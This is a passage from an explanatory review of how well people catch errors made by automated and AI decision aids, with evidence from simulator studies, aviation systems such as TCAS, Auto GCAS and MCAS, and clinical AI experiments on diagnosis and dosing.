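Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless see signs of automation bias in the veto group, which destroyed more withdrawn targets than the two middle groups. But the manual group did too, and automation bias can't easily explain its errors, since its members had to arm and fire every weapon themselves. Overload is a simpler explanation for at least some of the errors in the two groups, because seven of the eight happened in the busier session. The veto group may also have had less attention to spare than its light workload suggests. Mitchell and colleagues found that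 its members took about as long to answer messages as the manual group did, and suggest that keeping track of a system that acts by itself takes effort.

The veto group had the best overall score, which combined targets hit with penalties for mistakes, and the group with recommendations had the worst. The difference between them was significant in the busier session. The recommendation display drew attention to possible bottlenecks far in the future, and operators kept asking to postpone attacks while neglecting more urgent work. People using the plain timeline also fired every weapon themselves but did not have this problem, so the recommendation group's low score may reflect a badly designed display rather than a weakness of AI that only advises.

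Like overall accuracy, the score is a poor substitute for the catch rate. The veto group had the best score but also attacked many wrong targets, since the points for completing many attacks on time could outweigh the penalties for a few terrible ones. Cummings and Mitchell advise against veto where a wrong action would have severe consequences, as with weapons, and consider it better suited to reconnaissance.

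### Taking over is different from noticing

Single experiments are small, so it makes sense to pool them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation (DOA). "Degree" covers how many stages of the work the machine does and how much it does at each stage. The theory behind the meta-analysis is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. It predicts that more automation will improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails.

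Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For each study it ranked the arrangements by degree of automation and by results, treating differences that were not significant as ties. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always goes with better results and −1 if it always goes with worse ones:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

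Here *C* is the number of pairs of arrangements in which the more automated one did better, and *D* the number in which it did worse. *n*₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation and *n*₂ the number that differ in results. In the first capsule experiment, for example, both advice groups coped about equally well when they lost the aid, and the approval group coped worse than either. Of the three pairs, one is a tie, and in the other two the more automated arrangement did worse, so *τ* = −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

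Tau averaged +0.51 across 16 studies for performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine studies for performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Both averages differed significantly from zero and support the theory's trade-off. Tau reflects only the order of the results, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%.

More importantly for the choice between advice, approval and veto, the −0.34 measures how well people take over a task, not whether they notice a wrong output. If the hospital's dosing system crashes, the clinician knows to calculate the dose by hand, but if it displays 50 milligrams instead of 5, the clinician may never realise they need to take over. A clinician could miss that error on a busy night despite being skilled at calculating doses, or spot it despite being out of practice.

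The meta-analysis included following wrong advice as only one of several signs of poor situation awareness, so its measure is not a catch rate. The average tau over 11 studies was −0.29. Awareness fell with more automation in five studies, showed no relationship in four and rose in two. The first capsule experiment has a tau of −0.71, although its groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the wrong diagnosis.

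The meta-analysis reports a tau of −0.90 for taking over when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. It concludes that this is the critical boundary, and that people should stay involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. It included six studies that crossed the boundary, but the table of results shows that only two measured how people took over. Those two had values of −0.82 and −1, which average to about −0.90.

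Both studies come from the same research group and use the same capsule simulator, and neither shows that selecting actions is the critical step. In the experiment that produced the −0.82, students with recommended actions recovered as well as those with only a diagnosis, and only the students whose aid carried out the repairs did worse. The other study compared a diagnosis alone with an aid that both selected and carried out the repair, so it can't separate the effects of the two steps. Because it compared only two arrangements, its score could only be −1, 0 or +1.

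The evidence better fits a different boundary, between recommending an action and carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task and found that automating execution helped most in normal operation but made recovery worse after a failure. In the capsule experiment, the approval group got worse at stabilising the system by hand but not at diagnosing faults. Advice therefore seems to keep people in practice at carrying out a task, which is a good reason to prefer it where the AI may become unavailable. These results are much weaker evidence that people who receive advice will catch the AI's mistakes.

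### The dispute over professional operators

Most participants in these experiments were students. Only three of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used experts, and one more used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether scales of automation predict much about complex work. They then tested the theory with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room.

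In the study reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

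Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the theory properly. The automation guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve failed to close. A good assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show what happens when the assistant is wrong.

They also object that the measure of situation awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing that it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure, and eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did increase with automation, as the theory predicts.

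The objection about the valve is decisive for the catch rate, because the crews' response to the valve can't show how they would have treated wrong guidance. The objection about sample size is also fair, but it applies at least as much to the capsule study, with 14 students per group, and the drone simulation, with three people per level. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that students who have just learned a system may not behave like operators who have run one for years. Wickens and colleagues themselves accept that the theory's relevance to real workplaces is still an open question.

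### Busy reviewers and the default outcome

If people check equally well under approval and veto, the gap between the two is 1 − *p*, the share of wrong outputs to which the reviewer doesn't respond in time. In the capsule experiment, dealing with the alarm was the student's main job, so *p* was close to 1. Even a much larger version could therefore measure only how well attentive people judge a diagnosis, not how much the default outcome protects against errors when reviewers are busy elsewhere. An approval group and a veto group could have caught the same share of wrong diagnoses in that laboratory and still performed very differently on a crowded hospital ward.

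The drone simulation came closer to such conditions, because its operators sometimes lost track of a drone altogether. One left a drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following the plan. Forgetting a drone usually means a late or missed attack if an operator has to fire each weapon, but under veto the attack goes ahead even if commanders have withdrawn the target. The experiment had no approval group and far too few people to measure this difference.

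A proper test would show the same wrong outputs to three groups of busy reviewers. The first would work under approval, the second under approval with a compulsory wait, and the third under a veto with a window as long as that wait. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the guaranteed time, and comparing the last two would show the effect of treating silence as approval.

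## Pilots and cockpit automation

Professional pilots train for equipment failures throughout their careers, so one might expect them to catch automation's mistakes more often than students do. Some of the systems they work with only recommend a manoeuvre, while others take control, and the pilot must intervene to stop them.

### Wrong advice about ice

Ice can collect on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back that keeps the nose level. Either can stall, meaning the airflow breaks away and the surface stops producing enough force. The two recoveries are almost opposite, and using the wrong one makes the stall worse. If the wing stalls, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull it up and retract the flaps.

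Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two computer aids for this problem. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that identified the type of icing, and nine had a display that also recommended what to do. The pilots always chose and flew the response themselves, so both aids only gave advice.

Both displays improved the pilots' responses when the information was correct, but when it was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one. According to Manzey and colleagues, this was mainly because the pilots with an aid followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information worsened responses most when the display recommended an action and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

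Sarter and Schroeder suggest that in high-risk work, an aid that only describes the problem may be preferable unless its designers can assume that it is perfectly reliable. That standard is probably too strict. Suppose that adding a recommendation raises the share of correct responses by *G* percentage points when the aid is right and lowers it by *L* points when the aid is wrong. If the aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the recommendation helps overall when

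*e* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 30, the recommendation is worth adding if the aid is wrong less than one time in seven. These figures are invented, and the formula treats all wrong responses as equally harmful. An aid that is usually right but fails in the most dangerous conditions would have to be wrong less often than that.

Recommended actions made no significant difference in the space capsule experiment, perhaps because the students could look up clear readings. The pilots had to weigh a display against vibrations and control forces while approaching to land, and a recommended action may have let them skip checking whether the diagnosis matched what they felt.

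### Approving more than the pilot expected

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied how 30 Boeing 757 pilots approved actions proposed by automation. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions assigning an aircraft a route, height or speed. The automation proposed actions to carry out the clearances, and the pilots could refuse these proposals.

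Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance had incompatible goals. For example, a controller might ask a jet to descend quickly and slow down at the same time, which it often can't do. In others, the clearance made sense but the automation carried it out inappropriately.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have refused. They were especially likely to miss problems in how the automation carried out the clearance, most of all when it did more than they expected. This makes sense, because a pilot who has asked for a new altitude will check the altitude, but if the computer also deletes a speed limit, nothing prompts the pilot to check the speed. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

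When an action requires consent, someone has to respond, but they may not know everything they are agreeing to. In the hospital example, a clinician might correctly approve 5 milligrams of blood thinner without noticing that the same order cancels another medicine. An approval screen should therefore list every change the action will make, including those nobody requested.

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred approving automated actions in advance to having only a veto or to full automation, most often because approval kept them in control. They were more willing to accept veto when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both.

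### Problems that an autopilot hides

An autopilot can conceal a problem by correcting for it. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested whether pilots notice trouble sooner when they fly by hand. Twenty licensed pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller aircraft and called out anything that seemed wrong. In one scenario, an engine gradually lost power. In the other, ice slowly made the controls less effective, so the nose would rise unless the pilot or autopilot kept pushing it down. Each pilot flew both scenarios twice, once by hand and once on autopilot.

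Pilots took about 20 seconds on average to notice the engine failure, with or without autopilot. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots first saw it on an engine gauge, perhaps because they had more attention to spare for the instruments.

No instrument showed the ice. Pilots noticed it after an average of 77.7 seconds on autopilot and 69.8 seconds when flying by hand, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). Eight pilots on autopilot noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, so doing a task oneself does not guarantee noticing a problem.

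The simulator's control column moved whenever the autopilot moved the controls. Of the thirteen pilots who kept their hands on it during the automated icing scenario, two failed to notice the ice before the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not. The pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who kept them on the column may have been more careful, but feeling the column move is a plausible explanation. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues note that newer aircraft are switching to controls that don't move with the autopilot.

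The autopilot in this experiment worked as intended, so the results don't give a catch rate for automation errors. They do show how long it can take professionals to notice something that triggers no alarm, even when asked to report anomalies.

### How TCAS gives advice

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against mid-air collisions, for cases in which other safeguards have failed to keep two aircraft apart. In its usual form it gives advice, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre:

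1. About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Each aircraft's transponder replies with its altitude, and the delay in the reply gives its distance.
2. TCAS divides the distance by the speed at which it is shrinking to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest.
3. When roughly 20 to 48 seconds remain, depending on altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to respond.
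4. When roughly 15 to 35 seconds remain and the aircraft look likely to pass too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one goes up and the other down.
5. The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies at the vertical speed shown on the display until TCAS announces that the conflict is over.

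Pilots should begin to respond to a first advisory within five seconds. The advisory usually requires a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Reaching that rate from level flight takes another 3.1 seconds at the standard acceleration. If the two aircraft will be closest 25 seconds after the advisory, a pilot who responds after five seconds will have climbed or descended about 460 feet by then, compared with about 335 feet for a pilot who responds after ten.

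*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings to measure what pilots in Europe do. The recordings covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours, and contained 1,256 first resolution advisories, or about one per 7,200 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years.

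The study assessed the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using two standards. The strict one is met only if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The other allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration.

| Standard | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: correct vertical speed | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Allowing time to react and accelerate: correct response | 55.0% | 53.7% |
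| Allowing time to react and accelerate: correct or weak response | 86.4% | 82.1% |

The eight-second figure under the strict standard is too harsh, because even a pilot who starts on time from level flight needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required speed. The last row adds pilots who moved in the right direction but too slowly or too late. It suggests that most pilots neither ignore nor defy TCAS, but many don't do enough. For advisories to climb or descend, the share of correct responses never exceeded 33% under either standard.

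The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012) reported an estimate that American pilots complied with 65 to 70% of advisories that required a manoeuvre. The European and American figures may be based on different definitions of compliance, so they don't show that American pilots comply more often.

Pilots can also be right to depart from the advice. American rules let them disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the other aircraft. Some advisories may also be unnecessary because TCAS reacts to aircraft that controllers are already keeping safely apart. This possibility prompted Olszta and Olson to analyse 36,689 American advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots departed from the advice, but they found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft.

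Pilots can also lose the advice without knowing it. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 had TCAS set to a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected it by mistake. The display still shows nearby traffic in this mode, so a crew may not notice that resolution advisories are off.

### Überlingen and the autopilot option

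On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who was covering two workstations while some equipment was down for maintenance, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the advice to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller did not know about the TCAS advice and repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS first advised the crews to climb and descend, killing all 71 people on board.

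TCAS gave both crews correct advice, but the Tupolev's crew had to choose between it and a controller's order. German investigators found the rules for using TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Engineers also changed TCAS to reverse its advice more readily when both aircraft are moving in the same direction. But pilots have to follow the reversal too, and Michalski and Drozdowski found that they responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that reversed or strengthened an earlier one.

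In 2009 Airbus introduced another remedy, first on the A380, that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre. The pilot can disconnect it at any time, so the system now acts under the pilot's veto instead of only advising. This removes the delay while a pilot reacts and makes the aircraft less likely to climb too weakly or too hard. But the autopilot will also follow a wrong advisory, such as one based on a false altitude from the other aircraft, unless the pilot intervenes within seconds.

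The Airbus system that lets the autopilot fly TCAS manoeuvres might not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's crew started descending by hand at about the moment TCAS advised them to climb, and with the autopilot off, the Airbus system only shows pilots how to fly the manoeuvre.

### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters protects pilots who can't respond to advice. Hard turns can make pilots pass out by draining blood from the brain, and a conscious pilot may lose track of which way is up. Earlier systems only warned the pilot to pull up. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out that an incapacitated pilot can't act on a warning, and that frequent false alarms make pilots trust warnings less.

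Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path meets the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

*In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) gives the timeline of a recovery that year. A student pilot lost consciousness at 17,000 feet, and after 22 seconds the aircraft was diving steeply at about the speed of sound. The instructor, flying nearby, twice called on the student to recover. During a third call, at 8,760 feet, Auto GCAS began to pull the aircraft up. The instructor's advice was correct, but the student could not hear it. In the terms used earlier, *p* was zero, so the outcome depended entirely on what happened by default.

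The designers of Auto GCAS put avoiding harm to the pilot or aircraft first, avoiding interference with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. To find out when a recovery would count as interference, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers then calculated the last moment at which the strongest possible recovery would clear the ground. They called the time between these two points the "nuisance budget", and any recovery had to begin within it. Waiting this long prevents many unwanted activations, because a pilot who is awake and in control would normally have pulled up by then.

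Lockheed Martin helped develop the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, and its *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it counts up to an earlier date. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easier for an unconscious pilot than a distracted one. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

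There is less evidence on unwanted activations. Air Combat Command reports that development flights produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule from the section on measurement, the failure rate in similar conditions could still be as high as 0.18%. That figure concerns whether recoveries work, not whether they were needed. The best figure on unwanted recoveries comes from a test-squadron pilot, quoted by Jaros, who recalled three in 1,000 flight hours. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000 hours. Pilots also complained early on about activations during strafing, when they dive at a ground target to fire their guns.

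If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year with three unwanted activations per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have 360 a year, compared with one or two saves. The squadron's flying may have been unusually demanding, so the real number could be much lower. But even hundreds of brief, unnecessary climbs may be worth accepting to save a pilot, provided they don't happen at a dangerous moment, such as in close formation.

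Pilots can stop an automatic recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick, and can turn the system off. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says the test team originally let pilots override the recovery at all times. Tests then showed that an override of just 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. If an override is too easy to trigger, a pilot can therefore cancel the protection by accident, particularly when disoriented.

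### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on much weaker evidence. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS brought the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface on the tail. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

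MCAS detected a high nose from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

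Boeing relied on pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for. They had to notice the stabiliser moving when it shouldn't, bring the nose back with the switches on the control column, and then cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches between the seats. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The movement also stopped and restarted, while a typical runaway is continuous.

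Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would begin to respond within about three seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser movement without the other effects of a failed sensor. In a real failure, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. A later congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

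Three crews experienced this failure on passenger flights, and only one landed safely. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia cut power to the stabiliser and completed the flight with the help of an extra pilot travelling in the cockpit. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They reversed the nose-down movements more than 20 times but never cut power to the stabiliser, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

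On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but did not undo the movement it had already made. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the stabiliser extremely hard to turn with the hand wheel. The crew switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

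MCAS gave pilots less than the timed veto described earlier. It gave no warning before it moved the stabilizer, so pilots could only notice the movement and reverse it. The safety analysis still treated them as if they had a reliable veto.

### Why the outcomes differed

The arrangement alone doesn't explain these results, because Auto GCAS and MCAS both act without waiting for the pilot.

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
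|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Advice, or veto with the autopilot option | Veto | Veto in theory |
| Time | 15–35 seconds until the aircraft are closest | Acts at the last moment | Just under 10 seconds per full movement, repeatedly |
| Evidence | Replies from the other aircraft | Flight path and terrain map | One of two sensors |
| Visibility | Spoken instruction and display | Warning symbol, then an abrupt roll and pull | A turning wheel, amid other alarms |
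| How to stop it | Don't fly it, or disconnect the autopilot | Paddle switch | Reverse each movement, then cut the power |

A veto helps only if a person can notice an action, recognise that it is wrong and stop it before it does harm. Noticing alone can take up most of the available time. In Van Den Eijkel and colleagues' experiment, the fastest pilot took eight seconds to report the engine failure. The two cases are not directly comparable, because the stabiliser's movement turned a large wheel beside each pilot and was easier to see than a slowly failing engine. Even so, three seconds left almost no time to make sense of the other alarms.

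Waiting for better evidence can make it harder to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods studied this by having controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers work through hypothetical incidents in a future air traffic system. Aircraft would choose their own routes, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Stepping in early was hard to justify because the aircraft might resolve the problem themselves, but waiting meant taking over a situation that was already difficult. Computer alerts didn't solve this, because they typically came too early or too late. MCAS created a similar problem because each correction seemed to work for a few seconds, which gave pilots a reason to keep correcting instead of cutting power to the trim motor.

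Auto GCAS avoids much of this difficulty because a computer can wait until almost the last moment and still recover precisely. A person can't supervise that decision in the seconds available, so the system's safety depends mainly on its map, its prediction of the flight path and the testing of its recovery. The pilot's override helps, but the rule about when to act provides most of the protection against unwanted activations.

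Comparing two sensors would have given MCAS similar protection. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000. MCAS would act wrongly at that rate if it relied on one sensor, but on only one flight in 10 billion if it required high readings from both and they failed independently. A shared cause, such as the same maintenance mistake on both sensors, would make the real rate higher. The comparison would also shut MCAS down about twice as often as a single sensor fails. That tradeoff is good for a function that aircraft rarely need, but would be worse for a system whose absence is dangerous.

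Making an action visible helps most when it shows the pilot what the automation is about to do. On the F-16's display, two arrow-shaped symbols move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said the symbols helped them anticipate the system. The symbols could also encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground, because they show how much margin is left. MCAS had no display of its own, and pilots who did not know it existed had no reason to expect its next movement. The pilots Olson and Sarter studied had a milder version of this problem when automation did more than they expected.

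The Federal Aviation Administration allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares readings from both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always hold the nose up against it by pulling on the column. Pilots also train for the failure in a simulator. The software changes reduce the harm from a bad sensor reading even if the crew takes much longer than three seconds to understand it.

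## AI advice to clinicians

Clinicians usually have more time than pilots to question a computer. When an AI advises them, the share of its errors that get caught depends on how often they recognise and reject wrong suggestions.

### An aid that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI system breaks down. Forty-eight physicians listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI suggestion. The researchers had told them that the system was 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its suggestions to get steadily worse. The suggestions were correct for 90% of the sounds in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the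 on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, which gave the physicians another clue.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) said they had noticed the system getting less reliable, but 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong and each sound had only two possible answers, so physicians were right only when they rejected the suggestion. They therefore caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block, and random guessing would have caught 50%. Half the physicians classified each sound before they saw the suggestion, and their unaided accuracy did not change significantly between blocks, so the sounds had not become harder. From the second block on, physicians were less accurate with the AI than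 this group was without it.

The physicians also rejected good advice. Accepting every suggestion in the first block would have given them a score of 90%, but they scored 81%. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct suggestions, depending on how many physicians caught the single wrong one. Too much trust can't explain those rejections, and the physicians had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

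A physician may also reject wrong suggestions without realising that the system is failing. They may overrule it several times, treat each case as an ordinary disagreement, and never report a fault. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to find such faults because they can track results across many patients.

Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. None of the participants had a patient to examine, and real systems may decline more slowly or less steadily.

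### Anchoring on the first answer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. An obvious remedy is to have clinicians commit to a judgement first. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with physicians classifying sound recordings. Half saw the AI's suggestion before hearing the recording, while the other half classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion.

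Having physicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall. In the last block, those who judged first caught 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last block alone runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that judging first is a strong safeguard, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

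The physicians who judged first grew less confident in their own answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made the physicians doubt themselves. This doubt would have been reasonable for a physician who is right 75% of the time and believes the 96% figure. If the physician's errors are independent of the AI's, only the AI is right in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of cases, and only the physician is right in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%. The physician should therefore expect the AI to be right in 24/27, or 89%, of their disagreements. An accuracy figure that was true at installation can therefore discourage people from objecting after the system has deteriorated.

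Other evidence favours clinicians making their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, especially when it came with an explanation. A written explanation may anchor people more strongly than the word "abnormal". Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to read every image before opening the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection available.

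Asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice also creates a useful record, provided the software stores both that judgement and the final decision. The log then shows who switched and in which direction. The final decision alone can't distinguish a clinician who independently agreed with the AI from one who gave way to it.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded such switches among 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant looked for abnormalities in about three of 21 hand and arm examinations. They first judged each image without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis and confidence level. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, and gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

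| Group | AI's diagnosis | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified | Right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified staff, and wrong advice reduced students' accuracy more. Both groups had done better unaided on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so people could often have caught its mistakes.

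The table probably makes the AI look more helpful than it was. The "before" figures come from judgements of single images, and the "after" figures from whole examinations, when participants had seen every view. Across both groups, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. By the formula from the section on pilots, such an aid would be worth having even if it were wrong 74% of the time, which is hard to believe of an aid that answers a yes-or-no question. Seeing the other images probably raised accuracy on its own, which would have hidden part of the damage from wrong advice. Many participants also used phones or home computers, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

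### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, found a much higher catch rate. Thirty-eight physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The mock ward had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a suggestion from what they believed was an AI, and then chose again. Four of the six suggestions were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

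The researchers then asked the physicians whether they would stop the suggested dose if the system were about to give it automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones. The 83% catch rate is therefore for a hypothetical veto, because the system in the study only gave advice.

Those two rates give a *d′* of about 1.5. If one suggestion in 100 were unsafe, the physicians would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. Some of the physicians' objections to safe suggestions may have been reasonable, because nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis, and their own first choices varied widely.

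The 92% catch rate in the study's summary also counts physicians who did not stop the unsafe dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assume the senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose. The increase from 83% was not statistically significant, and physicians also asked for an opinion after 36% of the safe suggestions, so this safeguard would take up a lot of senior colleagues' time. Still, physicians wanted a second opinion more often after an unsafe suggestion (57% of cases) than before they saw any suggestion (40%). Junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones, and both groups stopped or escalated more than 90% of the unsafe doses.

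Explanations of the AI's reasoning made no visible difference. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 19 physicians, who looked at the AI's screen more when a suggestion was unsafe but gave the explanations no more attention. They also did not go back to the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. They had just chosen a dose themselves, so they may have needed only to see how far the AI's dose was from their own.

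Festor and colleagues also measured how far each suggestion moved the physician's dose:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (suggested dose − first dose)

A clinician who planned to give 8 milligrams, saw a suggestion of 5 and ordered 6 moved two-thirds of the way to the suggestion, an influence of 0.67. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe suggestions, even though physicians said they would stop far more of the unsafe ones. An extreme suggestion can therefore still change the dose ordered by a clinician who rejects it. A hospital that records the dose clinicians planned before seeing the suggestion could calculate influence from its logs. If influence were high on average and just as high for deliberately inserted errors, that would prove anchoring. The high average alone would not be enough, because good advice should also change doses.

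These were favourable conditions for catching errors. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the researchers had said that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Even so, two junior physicians withdrew their objections to an unsafe dose after the nurse argued for it.

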